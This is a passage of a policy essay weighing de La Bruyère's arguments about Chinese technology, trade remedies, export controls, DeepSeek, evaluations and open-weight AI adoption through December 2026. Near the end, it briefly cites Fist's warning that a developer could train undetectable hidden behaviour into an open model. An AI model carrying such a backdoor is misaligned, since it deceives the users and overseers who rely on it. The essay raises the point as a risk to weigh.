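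She then claims that every Chinese sensor risks collecting information for Beijing, and that China could turn them all off. Market share can't establish either claim. To collect data, a manufacturer would need a way to retrieve measurements from a sensor inside someone else's vehicle or building, and to disable the sensor it would need a remote connection or a fault planted in advance. An engineer could check a particular model for these, but de La Bruyère cites no such examination and no case of a Chinese LiDAR company collecting data this way or disabling a sensor. For the shutdown claim, she cites an article and a report by FDD colleagues. The companies' military links are a reason to inspect the equipment, especially at airports, but they don't show what it can do.

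Her claim about LOGINK, a Chinese logistics platform, depends less on guesses about hidden features. LOGINK exists to gather shipping information, and she says the Chinese government controls it. Its operators can presumably see whatever its users share. She does not establish how many ports and carriers rely on the platform to operate, which would determine whether Beijing could also use it to disrupt shipping. Her source on LOGINK is a 2021 report by her own firm. She gives no source for her most striking statement, that Beijing was monitoring Americans' movements as she spoke.

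In February 2025, de La Bruyère said that China had infiltrated "basically the entire U.S. telecommunications network", and she attributed this to the priority that Made in China 2025 gave to telecommunications equipment. Her source is a Wall Street Journal article about Chinese hackers. Hackers can break into equipment made anywhere, and she doesn't say whose equipment they entered. She also notes that American restrictions on Huawei and ZTE failed to keep the hackers out, as one would expect if they didn't need Chinese equipment. Without evidence that they did need it, the intrusions show that China is skilled at hacking, but not that its manufacturing gave it access to the network.

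### Her remedies and their price

De La Bruyère wants to close much of the American market to China. She would revoke permanent normal trade relations, which give Chinese goods the same tariff rates as goods from most other countries. She would then raise tariffs further and extend them to goods from Chinese-owned factories in other countries. Allies would have to adopt similar measures or lose access to the American market.

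Her proposals for American companies have become stricter. In 2023 she asked for procurement rules requiring contractors to diversify away from Chinese suppliers. By July 2025 she wanted to bar companies from federal contracts and tax credits if they produced goods, did research or stored data in China, and in January 2026 she extended the bar to companies that use Chinese components. The ban would cover Tesla, which builds cars in Shanghai and imports Chinese anode material. Tesla is also the main customer for Syrah's future output, so the ban would penalize a company that the new American graphite industry depends on.

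In February 2025, Aaron Friedberg, a commissioner, asked her whether she was proposing to push China out of the international trading system, and she said yes. She conceded that American consumers and producers would suffer "significant short-term harm", but saw no alternative because, in her view, gradual measures fail when companies doubt that the government will follow through. She cited Washington's decision to delay a ban on tax credits for batteries containing Chinese graphite, and said that nothing had happened in the market as a result. She overstated this, since Syrah had started production in 2024 and Novonix had signed its contract with Panasonic, though neither was a qualified supplier two years later.

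She has not put a figure on the actual harm, but she told Congress that the United States would lose some 11 million jobs and $1.2 trillion in output if China "subverts the global auto industry". Those numbers come from an industry association and appear to cover everything the American car industry supports, so the losses would be that large only if the whole industry disappeared.

Naughton, by contrast, would defend a limited number of critical technologies and otherwise keep buying cheaper Chinese goods, because trying to make everything at home would repeat what he considers China's own mistake. He would also invite Chinese solar companies to build factories in America, where engineers could learn from them. De La Bruyère warned in 2023 about a project of this kind, a solar factory in Ohio planned by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi and an American partner. Naughton's approach would cost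 less and spread manufacturing skills, but it offers less protection if Beijing decides to cut off supplies.

The U.S. government has adopted parts of her programme. The foreign-entity rules in the 2025 tax law deny some energy credits to projects with Chinese ties. The U.S. International Trade Commission listed tax incentives, tariffs and supply risks among battery makers' reasons for wanting American graphite. This suggests that rules about market access can change what companies buy without removing China from world trade.

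Tariffs have been less steady. A 25 percent duty has applied to one main category of Chinese graphite since 2019, and Washington extended it to another in January 2026. An additional emergency tariff on the first category reached 125 percent in April 2025 and fell to 10 percent in May. The emergency tariffs ended in February 2026 after a Supreme Court ruling, and a temporary 10 percent duty, set to expire in July, replaced them. De La Bruyère says companies need to see long-term resolve, which would have been hard to find in those rates for anyone deciding whether to build a graphite plant that takes years to qualify.

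## Why does she think the United States could lose the AI contest to China?

De La Bruyère thinks American companies are trying to build the best AI models, while China is trying to make good ones cheap and get the whole world to use them. She and Picarsic make this case most fully in *China Could Win AI Fight*, an October 2025 opinion article in the Daily Caller. They write that AI products compete on performance, price and scale of adoption, and that Beijing helps its companies on all three. Chinese companies improve performance by combining foreign and domestic technology with data from a closed system. Subsidies keep prices down, while a protected home market and state backing abroad provide scale.

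China would gain power from what other companies build on its models. In her July 2025 testimony for FDD, de La Bruyère said that DeepSeek had put China in a position to own "the algorithm layer of the AI era". She means the general models that support more specialised products, such as farm drones and robotaxis. She considers those products the real reward. The October article predicts that Chinese platforms will favour Chinese versions of these products, so countries that adopt the platforms will come to depend on both. Beijing could then shape how social media feeds rank information and how surveillance systems identify risks. In the testimony, she imagines an Iowa farmer who comes to rely on Chinese agricultural systems and eventually loses the farm to Beijing.

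In these texts, she warns about Chinese control of AI, not about AI escaping human control. In her 2023 statement on emerging technology and her January 2026 testimony on transport, the threat is also a government using technology against other countries. She asks for a "permissive regulatory environment" for American technology companies. A reader worried mainly about AI systems themselves could accept her account of China and still oppose that request.

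The October article appears to be her latest one devoted to AI, so her forecast predates all the 2026 evidence below.

### From export controls to market protection

She made this diagnosis before DeepSeek's success. FDD's *Commanding Heights* (2023), her joint statement with Picarsic to a House committee, argued that Washington was wrong to treat the competition as an innovation race. It quotes Qiaohai Shu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wrote in 2011 that betting on innovation was slow and risky, and that China had less ground to make up in applying technology. The statement also says that China spends about 10 percent of its research money on basic research, while other developed economies spend more than 70 percent "in particular fields". This compares a national total with selected fields, and according to a note in the statement, Chinese and American definitions differ.

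In 2023, the two analysts proposed wider export controls as a remedy. Washington was restricting Chinese companies by name, which they compared to whack-a-mole because other companies stood ready to take over. For example, while controls hit the chipmaker SMIC, a lesser-known memory-chip company, CXMT, kept growing. The analysts wanted to restrict whole sectors instead, and to limit American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive fields.

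By February 2025, de La Bruyère and Picarsic had come to put market protection ahead of technology denial. *What DeepSeek taught us about the gaps in US tech strategy* (Hinrich Foundation, 2025), another joint article, argues that DeepSeek had equalled OpenAI and Google at a fraction of the cost, using fewer chips, all of which complied with American rules. Denial had pushed Chinese companies towards designs that could use older, cheaper hardware. De La Bruyère and Picarsic still called denial "valid" because it can burden a rival.

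The October article adds open-source AI to the remedy. By "open-source" she usually means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Under this plan, the United States would shut Chinese AI out of its market, and American companies would release open models inside this "protected sandbox". Other American companies would then build factories and apps on those models, which would make the models more valuable. In her July testimony, de La Bruyère also asks for government help with training data and computing power, and for rules that let technology companies combine to match Chinese scale.

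The February article admits that allies would bear some of the harm from market protection. It could lead to escalating trade barriers, leaving other countries to protect their own markets, integrate more closely with the American one or move closer to China. Any that moved closer to China would enlarge the market for Chinese AI, which the policy is meant to limit.

### Did DeepSeek show that export controls fail?

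Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which researches innovation policy, drew nearly the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that the company's most impressive advances were comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. DeepSeek also relied on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Its founder had said that money was never the problem: "it's the embargo on high-end chips". Fist called export controls the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle to Chinese parity in AI.

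The two accounts of the chips are compatible, because a chip can comply with American rules and still be worse than the one its buyer wanted. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek from making a very good model, but its success doesn't show what it would have made without them. The founder's remark suggests it would have made a better one, though he also had an interest in seeing the embargo lifted.

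De La Bruyère's explanation of DeepSeek's success has shifted. In February 2025 she and Picarsic credited efficient engineering under constraint, but in October they wrote that "DeepSeek's distillation" showed why OpenAI's approach would fail. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities cheaply. If distillation was the main cause, DeepSeek needed a leading American model to copy, and American companies could slow it down by guarding their models' outputs. This would be a form of technology denial, which she thinks does little good.

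An official test found evidence against her claim that DeepSeek had matched the American leaders at a fraction of the price. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, summarises how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's centre for testing AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates", so a reader might suspect the testers of favouring American models.

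The next test, however, partly favoured China. In April 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher, but was about eight months behind the best American models. De La Bruyère's claim about price was therefore better supported in 2026 than when she made it, but her claim about equal performance was not. That eight-month gap was about the same as Fist's estimate a year earlier. The two estimates used different methods, but neither suggests that controls had stopped Chinese progress or that they had no effect on DeepSeek.

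Other analysts concluded that Washington should enforce the controls better. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, testified to Congress in April 2026. He urged it to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", and compared selling China advanced AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race. The comparison assumes that China is in that kind of race, which de La Bruyère disputes.

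Some of her colleagues are closer to Alperovitch's view. FDD's *Artificial intelligence*, a list of the institute's publications, includes "Why Export Controls Work", which three of them published in September 2025, less than a month before her October article. But other entries from that autumn offer some support for her article's claim that China will advance whether Washington withholds its technology or tries to entice China into adopting it. They describe Beijing turning away Nvidia's chips and banning foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

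Kyle Chan, who testified at the same hearing as Alperovitch, shares much of de La Bruyère's diagnosis. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI first than about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. He thinks export controls have slowed China for now but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent by 2025. Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large volumes because they can't buy the best manufacturing equipment.

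Chan also lists smuggled chips and computing power abroad among the likely reasons that Chinese labs stay close to American ones, so compliant chips can't explain the whole industry's progress. He thinks distillation doesn't explain it either, because Chinese researchers have published real innovations. He would keep the controls but put most of the effort into electricity supply, open models and computing for university research, whereas de La Bruyère would start by closing the market.

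### How the forecast looks in December 2026

The October article predicted that "everyone will start using Chinese AI platforms for everything," but gave no date. Fourteen months later, American companies have the strongest models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the American leaders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a Chinese model released in June as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December.

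Estimates of the gap depend heavily on which tests are used. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months. DeepSeek's own results placed V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, placed it eight months behind. Companies can tune their models for well-known public tests, which may explain part of the difference.

Adoption figures vary just as much, depending on whether one counts text or money. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Chinese models handled 55 percent of its tokens in the week of November 2, 2026, their 28th week in a row ahead of American models, according to *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The article's examples include Lindy, a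 San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, which replaced Anthropic's Claude with DeepSeek as its default model and said its AI running costs fell by about 95 percent.

In September 2026, the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of 400 business decision-makers, which estimated that 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Kimi, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 61 percent, and Meta's Llama led the Western models with 7 percent. But open models accounted for only 4 percent of what companies spent on AI models, the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社) reported in *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026).

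Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which de La Bruyère expected to lose, took 69 percent of business spending on AI, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits when closed models look successful, though it also reported a figure unfavorable to American AI: 89 percent of American companies' spending on open-source models went to Chinese AI. So far, de La Bruyère's forecast looks right about cheap, high-volume work but wrong that OpenAI's approach would fail.

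Her forecast for physical products has a stronger basis. Chan agrees that China's supply chains give it an advantage in making robots, and notes that the Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But he says that Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving technology, so China isn't ahead in every product that combines software and hardware.

Even wide use of Chinese models would not necessarily give Beijing control. A company can download an open-weight model and run it on American servers, where the Chinese developer can't read the data or switch the model off. It can also switch to another model. Lindy replaced Claude with DeepSeek, and could presumably replace DeepSeek too. This makes open models a weaker source of power than battery materials, where a new supplier needs years to qualify. Hosted services, such as DeepSeek's own chatbot,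 give the developer more control.

Fist advises caution because a developer could train hidden behaviour into a model, and nobody has a good way to detect it. Fist also notes that large organisations are slow to approve new software, so they may keep the first open model they choose. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is evidence of influence over what users read, which is much less than the power to govern markets and states.

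Beijing itself may also limit the spread of Chinese models. Hsu writes in the 2026 article *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to some models. Foreign companies could keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but they would lose later improvements and learn how much they had come to depend on them.

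### Would open American models help China copy?

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presents it as a low-cost rival to Chinese models. Amazon (2026) reports results on seven coding benchmarks and says Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all of them. On one, DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2 and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, both ahead of the best closed American models Amazon tested.

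The order changed on private tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses, where Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon chose those tasks, so Ergo's lead over Kimi needs outside confirmation. But Amazon had little reason to exaggerate how far its own model trailed Anthropic's.

Ergo is close to what de La Bruyère wants American companies to make, and Amazon released it while the American market was still open to Chinese models. Competition can evidently produce such models without a protected market. It is too early to tell whether businesses will choose Ergo over Kimi.

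Open release of American models fits awkwardly with the rest of her argument. She says China wins by acquiring foreign inventions and producing them more cheaply, yet Chinese companies could download an open-weight American model as easily as American companies could. Keeping Chinese products out of the United States would not stop them. She implies that openness gives away little because China obtains American technology anyway. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, while open release provides the whole model. If the best American models were open, Chinese companies could build on them immediately instead of spending months catching up.

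De La Bruyère would still keep military technology from China, which makes open release harder to defend. According to the 2023 statement, military and civilian are "different only in name" under military-civil fusion. If so, a powerful general-purpose model released for American start-ups would also be available to Chinese military researchers. She doesn't say how capable a model must be before its developer should keep it closed.

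Companies also need a way to make money from open models. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (Pottinger and Tobin, 2026) warns that cheap Chinese models threaten the returns on the roughly $700 billion that American companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. Matt Pottinger chairs FDD's China programme, and the article's account of Chinese strategy is close to de La Bruyère's. But free American models could reduce those returns too. Amazon can charge customers for running Ergo on its cloud servers, an option that companies selling access to their own models mostly lack. Chan suggests financial incentives for open models, and Fist suggests government prizes that pay out only if the winner releases its work openly.

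### Is AI a field where being first matters?

In her July 2025 testimony, de La Bruyère's exception for fields where being first can be decisive covers "cross-cutting disciplines" as well as materials science. AI seems to be one of these disciplines, since researchers already use it to look for drugs and design chips. But in October she and Picarsic wrote that the AI contest is "not a race, where moving fastest matters". They didn't explain why AI falls outside the exception.

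The Asia Society article rejects the idea of a decisive lead in AI, arguing that AI has no finish line and that competitors will reproduce each advance. It points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. So far, Chinese companies' record of following within months supports both this view and de La Bruyère's. One argument for treating AI as a race, however, is that the leading models may speed up research, including research on the next models, so that a small lead grows.

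But being first has earned the leading American companies more than she expected. Their share of business spending rose in 2026, which helps them pay for the computing power behind later models. According to Chan, four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. He says the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest depended only on computing power and reaching human-level AI first.

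The value of a six- or eight-month lead also depends on how the model is used. The lead matters little to a company choosing a model to answer customers' emails, but it could matter a great deal to an intelligence agency searching for software flaws that nobody has fixed. The same general-purpose model can do both jobs.
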